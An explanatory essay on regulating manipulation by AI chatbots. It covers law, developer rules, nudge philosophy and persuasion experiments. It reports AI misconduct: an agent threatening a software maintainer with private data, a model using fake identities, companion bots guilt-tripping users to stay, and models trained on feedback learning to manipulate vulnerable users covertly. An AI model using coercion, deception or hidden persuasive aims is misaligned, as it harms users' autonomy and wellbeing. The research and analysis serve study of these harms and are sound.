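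This way of putting the question helps in case B. The company would say that the user could have avoided the injury by pressing a button. The FTC could reply that the company created the obstacle by having its chatbot plead with him to stay. That reply is easier to make if his dependence grew gradually than if he was a new user who heard a single plea, since someone who installs an app for companionship has little reason to expect that he will later find it hard to leave.

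American law covers small harms more readily than the EU ban does, because many small injuries can add up to a substantial one, but it covers psychological harm less readily. Under the 1980 statement, emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the lonely user's lost wages would matter more than his distress. To judge whether a practice is deceptive, the FTC considers its effect on a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a particular group, on a reasonable member of that group.

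The FTC has begun to demand evidence from AI developers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to minors and how they make money from users' engagement. It used section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. In 2026 it also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. None of these steps is a finding of wrongdoing, and nobody yet knows how the FTC would apply the avoidability test to pressure from a chatbot.

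### Companion-chatbot laws

Two American states have laws in force specifically on companion chatbots, and neither law uses a resistance test. New York's has applied since November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one.

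California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Its reasonable-person test concerns deception rather than resistance. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is not. Every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

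Both laws set requirements for operators that don't depend on how strong-willed their users are, so compliance is easy to check. But a company could comply fully and still keep the plea in case B, where the user has never thought the chatbot was human. Writing about the AI Act's disclosure rules, Krook argues that people form close attachments to chatbots they know are software, and that labels may even increase their trust.

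### Developers' own rules

AI companies also set rules for their models. These rules matter because a developer can shape a model's behavior before anyone uses it, while regulators usually act afterwards.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a policy on severe risks from advanced models. The framework sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm at scale. Researchers have begun testing for such abilities, as in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The level depends on how far a model can move people in general, so it can't settle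 whether a particular message wronged a particular person. Resistance matters indirectly, because a model is less capable of manipulation if more people withstand it.

Anthropic's constitution, published in 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Its rules on influence concern the methods Claude uses. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and it should take it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Businesses that build on Claude may not make it use false urgency or threats against their users' interests. Under these rules, the threat in case A is wrong even though the maintainer refused, and the assistant in case D did nothing wrong even though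 the smoker could not help being convinced.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for model behaviour, gives more weight to purpose. An assistant should not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. The 2025 versions also bar models from helping to tailor political messages to exploit a particular person's or group's characteristics, but allow general political persuasion. This rule depends on how the message is made, so a tailored message would break it even if every recipient ignored the message.

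Developers have a practical reason to write rules this way. A model writing a message usually can't determine whether the reader will be able to resist it, but it can detect, at least roughly, whether the message contains a false deadline. The table compares the factors in each rule.

| Rule | Means | Effect | Intent | Ability to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | An aim to distort behaviour can replace a distorting effect | Average member of the targeted group, sometimes the individual |
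| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting a listed vulnerability | Same, without proof of impaired decision-making | Same | Presumed to be lower in the listed groups |
| EU consumer directive | Unfair, misleading or aggressive practice | Likely change in a consumer's decision | Not generally required, but knowledge of a misfortune counts | Average consumer, or average member of a vulnerable group |
| US unfairness test | Any business practice | Substantial injury, actual or likely | Not required | Whether consumers could reasonably avoid the injury |
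| New York and California companion laws | Missing disclosures or safety procedures | Matters mainly for private lawsuits in California | Not required | Not considered |
| Google DeepMind's capability level | Manipulative ability of any kind | Severe harm at scale | Concerned with misuse | Indirectly, through how far people's beliefs and behaviour change |
| Anthropic's constitution | Exploiting weaknesses or bypassing reason | Users' interests matter | Willingness to disclose the influence is a guide | Not required |
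| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Manipulation, omission, exploitative political targeting | Not required | Pursuing an agenda | Not required |

A weakness of company rules is that the company writes them, can change them and mostly judges its own compliance. Models also don't always follow them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities against a real maintainer, which the constitution plainly rules out. But a published rule can have some legal force in the United States. If a company tells consumers that its assistant will not manipulate them and the assistant does, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that any of them was unable to resist the chatbot.

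## What makes an influence resistible

A regulator deciding whether the average user could have resisted a chatbot needs some idea of what resisting involves. Philosophers have worked on this mostly in a debate about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that make one option more likely without removing the others. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, wrote that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", but admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai (2013) tried to supply one in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*.

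### Saghai's three conditions

An influence is resistible, on this account, if the target is able to oppose the pressure when she does not want to go along with it. It is easily resistible if she can do so without effort. Saghai argues that she can resist easily when three conditions hold:

1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the response that the pressure triggers.
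3. No influence or circumstance significantly undermines her relatively effortless use of those two capacities.

A person can meet the first condition without being told about the influence. People often notice when they are about to act against their own aims, just as a cyclist riding on autopilot notices a hole in the road. They are most likely to notice when their preferences are settled. A diner who has sworn off salt will probably notice herself reaching for the crisps, but a diner with no view about salt has no conflict to notice. If an influence creates a preference where there was none, it makes little sense to ask whether the person could have refused had she not wanted to accept. Saghai first said that his test does not apply to such influences, but later said that they may or may not be easy to resist.

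The capacity to inhibit a response includes willpower, but also the ability to stop oneself from jumping to a conclusion.

The third condition matters most in practice. It fails under time pressure, stress, fatigue, anxiety, distraction or mental overload, and when people submit to someone they see as an authority. An influencer must not create such circumstances or target someone already in them. Saghai's example is a television advertisement that viewers can resist, but not easily, in which a monotonous voice reads out a medicine's side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people.

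For influences on groups, he uses the average person in the group as the benchmark. He says that mathematicians, for example, are more likely than other people to resist misleading statistics. Expertise may help less than this suggests. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder for an AI to persuade, but people with expertise in the subject were not.

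The lonely user in case B probably meets the first condition. He can see the chatbot's plea, and he knows he has to get up for work. But if he believes the chatbot will suffer, he may take the message as news about a friend rather than as pressure. The second condition is harder to judge. Closing an app takes one tap, and on an ordinary evening he might manage it.

The third condition is the hardest for him to meet, because it is three in the morning and he is exhausted. Every night he stays makes him more tired the next night, so the app helps create the fatigue that makes its plea effective. On Saghai's account, the plea is not easily resistible for him, but it may still be resistible, since he might get to bed with great effort.

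This describes his problem better than the English duress cases could. Under *Bowen*, jurors would want to know whether he had a recognised condition. Saghai's test depends on how circumstances affect a person's capacities, so tiredness counts whether or not it is a diagnosed condition. The benchmark still matters, because an average user who could easily close the app at seven in the evening perhaps could not at three in the morning after a hundred nights.

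### Effective influences and false ones

In *Should 'nudge' be salvaged?*, one of several replies to Saghai in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Wertheimer asks whether an influence can be "both easily resistible and yet rarely resisted". If almost everybody gives in, that seems to be evidence that resisting is hard, but perhaps people could easily refuse and choose not to.

Saghai did not answer this question directly, but his definition suggests an answer, because it concerns only people who do not want to go along with the influence. Suppose a driving-licence form registers applicants as organ donors unless they tick a box, and 95 in 100 leave the box empty. If only 5 of the 100 objected to donating and all 5 ticked the box, the form was very effective and easy to resist. If 40 objected and 35 of them failed to tick it, the form was just as effective but hard to resist.

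A regulator investigating a companion app should therefore start with the users who were trying to leave. Doing so is unusually easy in case B, where the chatbot pleads with people as they log off.

Resistibility is harder to judge when an influence changes what people want. Wertheimer imagines a diabetic who ignores advice to exercise until someone tells him that diabetes can cause impotence. The warning makes him want to exercise, but without that desire he could easily stay on the sofa. Under Saghai's definition, it is unclear whether the warning controlled him.

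Deception caused more disagreement. One campaign told students, accurately, that 81 percent of college students in Montana had four or fewer alcoholic drinks a week. Saghai considers this a nudge. He thinks the campaign would no longer have been easy to resist if it had inflated the figure, because students expect the authorities to tell the truth and so lower their guard. Wertheimer is not convinced, because the students' wish to fit in seems to explain the campaign's influence in both versions, and it is not clear to him why a false number should be harder to resist than a true one.

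Bovens objects in *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?* that the students can easily tell that somebody is trying to influence their drinking. That meets Saghai's first condition, which requires only that they be able to notice the pressure, even though they cannot tell that the figure is false. Gerald Dworkin, another critic, argues that deception leaves people's capacity to resist intact, though he accepts that it may stop them from using it.

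Saghai's reply, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, concedes Dworkin's point and adds that whether a particular lie is easy to resist is a question of fact. It rejects Bovens's argument about another disputed case, an experiment in which researchers gave people false memories of having loved asparagus as children. The participants thought the study was about food preferences and personality, so they had no reason to suspect that anyone was trying to change their tastes.

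That answer works for the asparagus but not for every lie. Someone who believes a false statement often feels no pressure that she could resist. If a hotel falsely tells a traveller that only one room is left, she wants to book it because she believes the claim. She needs a way to check it, and more willpower would not help her. It is more natural to object to the hotel's message because it is false than because it is strong.

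### Resisting without noticing

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue against a condition that most of Saghai's critics had accepted, that a nudge must be transparent to be resistible. In their example, Giovanni, the head of a company, wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the cafeteria put them at eye level and tells nobody why. Jacob, an employee who has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for the healthier option and takes it. He does not know that the position of food affects what people choose, and he could not easily have found out, yet he resists the nudge without difficulty.

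Jacob felt no temptation, so one might object that he had nothing to resist. De Marco and Douglas add Liliana, who is on a diet and is tempted by the chocolate pudding, partly because of where it is. She reminds herself that one exception makes the next one easier, and takes the salad. In another version, she imagines the pudding is mud, and the temptation fades. She notices her temptation but not Giovanni's part in it.

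A critic could still say that Liliana resisted the pudding but not the nudge, because resisting a nudge requires intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas accept that intentional defiance is one way to resist a nudge but deny that it is the only way. If it were, we would have to accept the implausible conclusion that a well-meaning manager who put the salad at eye level was doing something seriously suspect whenever diners could not readily detect the nudge, even if its effect was tiny and anyone who wanted pudding could easily take it.

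The example of Jacob is a successful counterexample to Saghai's original first condition, but a weaker one to the version in his reply. That version allows people to recognise a conflict with their goals unconsciously and to control themselves through habit, which is roughly how Jacob avoids the snacks. It is still disputed whether a person must also be able to detect that something is influencing her. Liliana's case suggests that this isn't necessary.

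In a separate post, De Marco distinguishes resisting an influence from resisting someone's attempt to influence. A manager who wants to sell pudding might put the salad at eye level by mistake. A customer who takes the salad because of its position resists the manager's attempt but not the influence of the placement. If the manager had placed the food by tossing a coin, there would be no attempt to resist, but the placement would affect customers just as much.

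This distinction is useful for software. Even if the sales assistant in case C settles on an appeal that no human chose, the borrower still has an influence to resist. In case A, the maintainer stops the agent from getting its code accepted, but the threat may influence him in other ways, such as by frightening him into giving up the project.

### What disclosure can do

Disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting an influence. Jacob resists without any disclosure, and the user in case B could know everything about the plea and still be unable to put down his phone. The New York and California rules on telling users that a chatbot is not human would more obviously make it easier to resist if people could resist only what they can notice.

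What a company discloses also matters. De Marco and Douglas distinguish facts about the surroundings (the snacks are at eye level), facts about their effect (people tend to take what is at eye level) and facts about the nudger (Giovanni put them there for that reason). The statement "You are talking to an AI" discloses none of these facts. A user who reads it doesn't learn that the plea keeps people online or that the company chose it for that reason. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people they were talking to an AI made practically no difference to how much it persuaded them, but that also revealing its persuasive aim and instructions cut the effect by about half.

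This gives some support for fuller disclosure, and earlier research cited in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also found that a warning can prompt people to argue back. But people who notice an influence may still not resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had people rank three shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, people noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, yet they moved further towards its recommendation.

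Disclosure can even make refusal harder. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer that enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, and tells them it does so to increase their savings. Some employees may take this as expert advice and stay in for that reason. A chatbot that says it has chosen a loan to suit the user's finances might have the same effect.

A company should not be able to argue that a user could have resisted merely because it told him what it was doing. If he finds it hard to resist because he has trouble stopping himself, or because it is late at night, a notice doesn't make it easier, and an app that simply said goodbye would help him more. There are still other reasons to require disclosure, such as holding companies to account.

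### Four meanings of "could not resist"

So far, "could not resist" has mostly meant that refusing took too much effort. The phrase has at least three other meanings in ordinary speech and in law, and people arguing about AI influence can easily misunderstand each other by using different ones.

Saying that a person could not resist an influence may mean that he was physically or psychologically unable to refuse. A viewer, for example, cannot decide to ignore an image that flashes past too quickly to see. It may also mean that the person could refuse only with great effort, like the user in case B, or that he could refuse easily but only by giving up something nobody should have to give up. Or it may be a prediction that someone in his position will probably give in. In case C, the borrower can easily turn down each appeal and loses nothing by refusing, but one of the fifty attempts is likely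 to work.

Duress mostly concerns the harm that would follow from refusing. Joseph Toscano, the chiropractor in the New Jersey case, could have left the false medical report blank, but he feared what would happen to him and his wife if he did. Willpower has little to do with this, and Saghai's three conditions don't cover it. A robbery victim, for example, notices the pressure at once and may be calm.

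Saghai deals with threats through a separate requirement. To preserve freedom of choice, an influence must be easy to resist and must also leave the person with at least the options she had before. The robber takes away the option of keeping both her money and her life, and self-control cannot restore it. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, similarly observe that someone can effectively remove an option by attaching a severe enough consequence to it. How severe the consequence must be is a moral question, which psychologists cannot answer by measuring willpower.

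With manipulation, the question is more often whether a person was unable to resist, how much effort resisting took, or how likely they were to resist, and each needs different evidence. A company's records may show how many users gave in, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard the others found it to refuse, and almost no evidence of whether a particular user was unable to. Some philosophers treat a nudge's success as a sign that it is hard to resist, though De Marco and Douglas doubt that the relationship is so simple. Nine people in ten may accept a free upgrade because they like it, while a message that works on only one person in a hundred may be impossible for that person to refuse.

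In a lawsuit over case C, the company would argue that no single appeal was hard to refuse, the borrower would reply that the series as a whole was likely to succeed, and both could be right. The EU's AI Act allows a similar argument, because its preamble refers to inability while the European Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold.

A resistibility standard concerns what someone "could not reasonably be expected to resist". That wording fairly naturally covers how much effort resisting takes and what the person would lose by resisting, but it is poorly suited to how likely people are to resist. Most people break their New Year's resolutions, for example, yet one can still reasonably expect them to do better.

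### Irresistible but innocent, resistible but wrong

Choosing one of these meanings does not settle whether an irresistible influence is wrong. In case D, the smoker cannot help being convinced by good reasons to quit. Saghai would say the argument is irresistible only in the sense that a reasonable person ought to accept it. The assistant puts no irresistible pressure on the smoker, who can examine each reason and could have rejected the conclusion if he had found a mistake.

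This reply depends on the smoker being able to assess what he hears, which can be hard even when what he hears is true. Wertheimer describes a drug that reduces a patient's risk of a disease from 2 percent to 1 percent. A doctor can truthfully say that the drug halves the risk or that it lowers it by one percentage point, and the first version will persuade more patients. A patient who hears only that version has a real reason to take the drug but a poor idea of how strong the reason is.

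Other irresistible influences seem innocent even though they involve no argument. An employer may offer a job on terms too good to refuse. Bovens imagines a health campaign so successful that people who used to eat a Big Mac for breakfast say they could no longer bring themselves to do it, even if they wanted to. He sees nothing to regret in that, and he doesn't object to a campaign after which parents who used to hit their children in a rage find that they can't.

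These examples refute the rule that every irresistible influence is wrong, but they don't refute a resistibility standard. Weak threats are a more serious problem for the standard. Suppose the private data in case A is just an old email address that anyone can find online, and the maintainer easily refuses. The agent still did something wrong, because it threatened him to get its way when it should have shown that its code was good.

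A defender of the standard might call this a failed attempt, and say that the law can punish attempts at irresistible pressure. But if the maintainer had given in to avoid a fuss, the threat would have succeeded even though it was easy to resist.

The defender could also say that such a threat is too trivial to warrant legal action. That is often right, since nobody wants a regulator to investigate every rude message. But the seriousness of a threat depends only partly on how easy it is to resist. If the agent sent the same weak threat to a million maintainers, a regulator might have good reason to act even though nearly all of them could ignore it.

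In his reply, Saghai denies that control makes an influence wrong or that its absence makes one right. He thinks control matters most when it affects choices that shape a whole life, such as whether to have children, and he would let public health authorities use quite controlling methods to influence minor choices.

### Looking at the means first

Wertheimer thinks the effect of an influence on a person's freedom depends on how it works, not how strong it is. Bovens reaches a similar view by imagining a government that announces it will put subliminal images into films and lists them all on a website. Everyone could find out about the images, but people would still be upset if the images coaxed them into becoming organ donors. Bovens suspects they would object because they had no part in the change, whereas a diner who comes to like salad does so partly through her own choices.

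This suggests a compromise in which resistibility matters only when the means of influence are suspect. A regulator would not need to ask whether the smoker in case D could have resisted, because the assistant gave him good reasons. The threat in case A would be wrong even if it were easy to resist, and its strength would affect only how serious the wrong was.

The compromise works well for sound arguments, lies and threats. It works less well for flattery, emotional appeals and default settings, where the means may be suspect because the influence is strong. A chatbot message such as "I'll miss you" at the end of a conversation is harmless to most people, but it may be exploitative if the company sends it to a man who has slept badly for weeks. Saghai calls a default or a way of presenting information a nudge if it is easy to resist, and a "behavioural prod" if it is not, although the technique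 may be the same.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues' framework for people who design algorithms lists five kinds of reasons why influence may be unethical: secrecy, harm, reduced agency, invasion of privacy, and serving someone else's interests or power. Irresistibility is one of five ways influence can reduce agency. The others are removing options, attaching disadvantages or offers to them, acting without consent, and bypassing reason.

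On this approach, the feeble threat in case A is suspect because it attaches a penalty to refusal and misuses personal information, even if the maintainer easily resists it. Case B raises concerns about harm, the company's interests and irresistibility, and about secrecy if the company hides why the chatbot pleads. The framework doesn't assign weights to these concerns, so two regulators could apply it to the same message and disagree. It would work better as a checklist for designers than as a rule enforced by fines.

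Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also write that someone whose action results from a mechanism he cannot resist is not morally responsible for the consequences. People who act under duress are excused for a similar reason. This reasoning would help the user in case B if his employer blamed him for missing work, but it would not by itself show that the company had wronged him.

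## What experiments show about resisting AI influence

Regulators can measure how many people give in, and how that number changes when researchers alter one thing about the situation, but they cannot observe how hard a user found it to refuse. Suppose researchers randomly assign volunteers to a pushy chatbot or a neutral one, and 60 percent of the pushy chatbot's users make a bad choice, compared with 30 percent of the neutral one's. The pushiness then accounts for about half of the bad choices in the first group, but nobody can tell which of those choices it caused.

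### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in March 2026, reports experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, recruited through crowd-work platforms. Each person gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave an opinion again.

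Participants were randomly assigned to one of three ways of learning more. One group turned over information cards without talking to an AI. A second group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden aim, such as getting people to prefer the riskier of two funds, and instructions not to deceive them. A third group talked to the same model with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compares AI persuasion with written persuasion, not with neutral information.

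Participants could then act on their opinions by donating part of a bonus payment to a campaign group, investing a small extra sum, or trading some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. In the table, people "changed sides" if they initially disagreed with the cards or the model and then crossed the midpoint of the scale.

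| Subject and outcome | Cards, no AI | AI with a hidden aim | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance, where it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides. In policy it changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health it beat the cards only when told to manipulate, and it had no clear effect on spending. Participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safety training. The health cards were also unusually persuasive.

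The last two columns are mostly close together, although the model behaved very differently in the two conditions. In the policy conversations, 30 percent of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 9 percent when it was given only the hidden aim. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. A rule about which methods a model may use would therefore treat these two versions very differently, while a rule based on how many people can resist would treat them almost alike.

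Methods are not easy to measure either. The researchers used a language model to count the tactics, and it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on deliberately difficult examples.

Results also differed between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an Indian regulator could not safely rely on British results to define the ordinary user.

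King (2026) announced the findings for DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and cautioned that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The sums at stake were small, and someone who will risk a dollar on a chatbot's advice may be much more careful with a pension.

### Hidden aims and sponsored books

An AI system can lead people astray without sophisticated techniques. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine making everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with a neutral assistant, an assistant that secretly aimed to steer them to a harmful option, or one that had the same aim and a list of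 established manipulation techniques.

In the financial decisions, participants switched to a harmful option about 60 percent of the time after talking to either manipulative assistant. The rate for the neutral assistant appears in the paper as both 28 and 36 percent. In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42 percent for the manipulative assistants and 13 percent for the neutral one. The list of techniques made almost no difference. At least three-quarters of the participants who talked to a manipulative assistant found it helpful, so a regulator who waited for complaints would probably miss most cases.

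The choices were hypothetical, which may have made people careless. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition. This was ethically right, but it means the study provides little evidence about the people for whom courts in duress cases are most willing to make allowances.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to receive from a catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored titles near the top, 22 percent of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot actively promoted those titles, 61 percent did. Because the researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, the quality of the books cannot explain the difference.

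It would be odd to say that these readers could not resist, because most of them probably had no wish to avoid sponsored books. When offered a dollar instead of their book, they were about as willing as other participants to keep the book. After they learned about the steering, the share who kept it fell by about five percentage points from roughly a third. The chatbot was covert and very effective, but most of these people ended up with a book they were content with.

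### Expert persuaders and ordinary conversation

Jurors' ideas about how much pressure a person can withstand come mostly from dealing with other people, which may be a poor guide to AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human persuaders argued for political positions in text conversations. On a 100-point scale, randomly recruited members of the public moved people's opinions by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13. The debaters included four world champions, had prepared for hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. When the researchers coached them using the AI that had beaten them, they improved only slightly.

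In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. So someone who has resisted every salesman and campaigner she has met may still give in to a chatbot.

This does not make the chatbot's influence wrongful. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, which makes these conversations more like case D, where the assistant gives a smoker good reasons to quit, than like the guilt trip in case B. Part of the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies, which averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A reader who receives 294 words of argument at once has little time to check any of it, so even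 influence that consists only of reasons can be hard to assess.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. The man in case B, for example, lost his job because of what he did at night, regardless of what he came to believe about the chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 adults in Britain and measured whether they signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared only 15 combinations of models and strategies, and the second only 8, so they could have missed a moderate connection between changing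 opinions and getting signatures. Still, the results give regulators good reason to measure actions directly.

The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Many of them may have needed only a reminder.

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people decide what to talk about. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

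Opinions in the covert-persuasion group moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points in a different group after a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the people whose conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert arguments may have been too brief. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it, which is a drawback for the provider.

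These findings are reassuring about secret political persuasion, and they suggest that many laboratory results overstate what happens in ordinary use. They are less reassuring about companion apps, because a chatbot designed to keep people online can try to do so every time a user says goodnight, while one designed to promote basic income has to wait for someone to mention money or work.

### Labels, warnings and exposed tactics

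In the British experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a plain "AI-generated" label made practically no difference, apparently because 98 or 99 percent of people in every group, including the one that saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. The notice that roughly halved the effect quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its purpose.

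In the experiment with free e-books, researchers warned some participants that the chatbot would promote certain titles and marked those titles "Sponsored". Of these participants, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61 percent without the warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

The most detailed warnings had the largest effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Half of them used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and began tagging replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could click on a tagged reply to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them, and the aim it might serve.

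People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. DISARM may have worked much better than the "Sponsored" label because it showed people which words to distrust, and because the chatbot's aim was bad for them, whereas a reader who learns that a novel is sponsored may still want to read it.

Participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups were probably about equally strong-willed, but they differed in what they knew. If a company argues that a reasonable person would have resisted its chatbot, a court should therefore ask what that person would have known about the chatbot's purpose. That knowledge could matter more than how strong-willed the court imagines the person to be.

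DISARM is not ready for general use, however. The interface identified the chatbot's tactics from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real manipulator would not supply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. A regulator might be able to demand a system's instructions from its provider, but those would not reveal tactics the system had learned in training.

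Users who saw the warnings still showed no resistance in about 40 percent of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty. They lost trust in the chatbot more readily than they gave up their intention to follow its advice. The experiment covered a single session, so it is unclear whether people would still read the tags after a month.

### Who gives in

Very different patterns of opinion change can produce the same average. If opinions move by 12 points on average, everyone may have moved 12 points, or about one person in eight may have moved almost the whole length of the scale while the others did not move at all. Each participant normally experiences only one version of the experiment, so researchers cannot see what the same person would have done in the other version.

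Experiments that compare groups of people have not clearly shown who is most susceptible to AI influence. In the experiments with debaters, AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. Sabour and colleagues found that people with low self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial choices, but they tested many traits on a small sample, and the link with self-esteem was weak. These results would be of little help to a legislature that wanted to list the people who need protection from AI persuasion.

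Companion apps offer better evidence about people who are trying to refuse. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. Roughly two in five of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making him feel guilty, hinting at something he would miss, or writing as though the chatbot were physically holding him back. One app, designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so they are avoidable.

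The researchers then tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. Compared with a plain goodbye, the most effective messages increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. The main reasons were curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The figure is hard to interpret because it counts people as engaged even if they stayed to tell the chatbot off or politely said goodbye again. A few extra messages are also very different from the hundred nights in case B. Still, a comparison with a plain goodbye is what a regulator needs, and a company could run one on its own users in a few days.

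*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an automated analysis by Anthropic's researchers of about 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models. It classes a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead a user to form a distorted picture of reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. The researchers found signs that such a distortion had happened in 0.048 percent, and signs that people had acted in ways they would not otherwise have chosen in 0.018 percent. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters than in technical work such as programming.

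These percentages are tiny, but at a hundred million conversations a day, even the first would mean about 76,000 severe cases. They are also uncertain, because the researchers could see only the conversations. A user who sends a message the AI wrote for him and later regrets it may never mention it to the AI. The study was also observational, so it cannot show how many of these people would have reached the same beliefs without the AI.

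Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Developers use such ratings to train their models, which can teach the models to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. Only some of these users rewarded manipulative or harmful answers. Even when they made up just 2 percent of users, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

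A regulator who tested such a model on ordinary volunteers would probably find nothing wrong with it. Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the manipulation by adding safety training and by having another model screen the training data. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes the manipulation became subtler.

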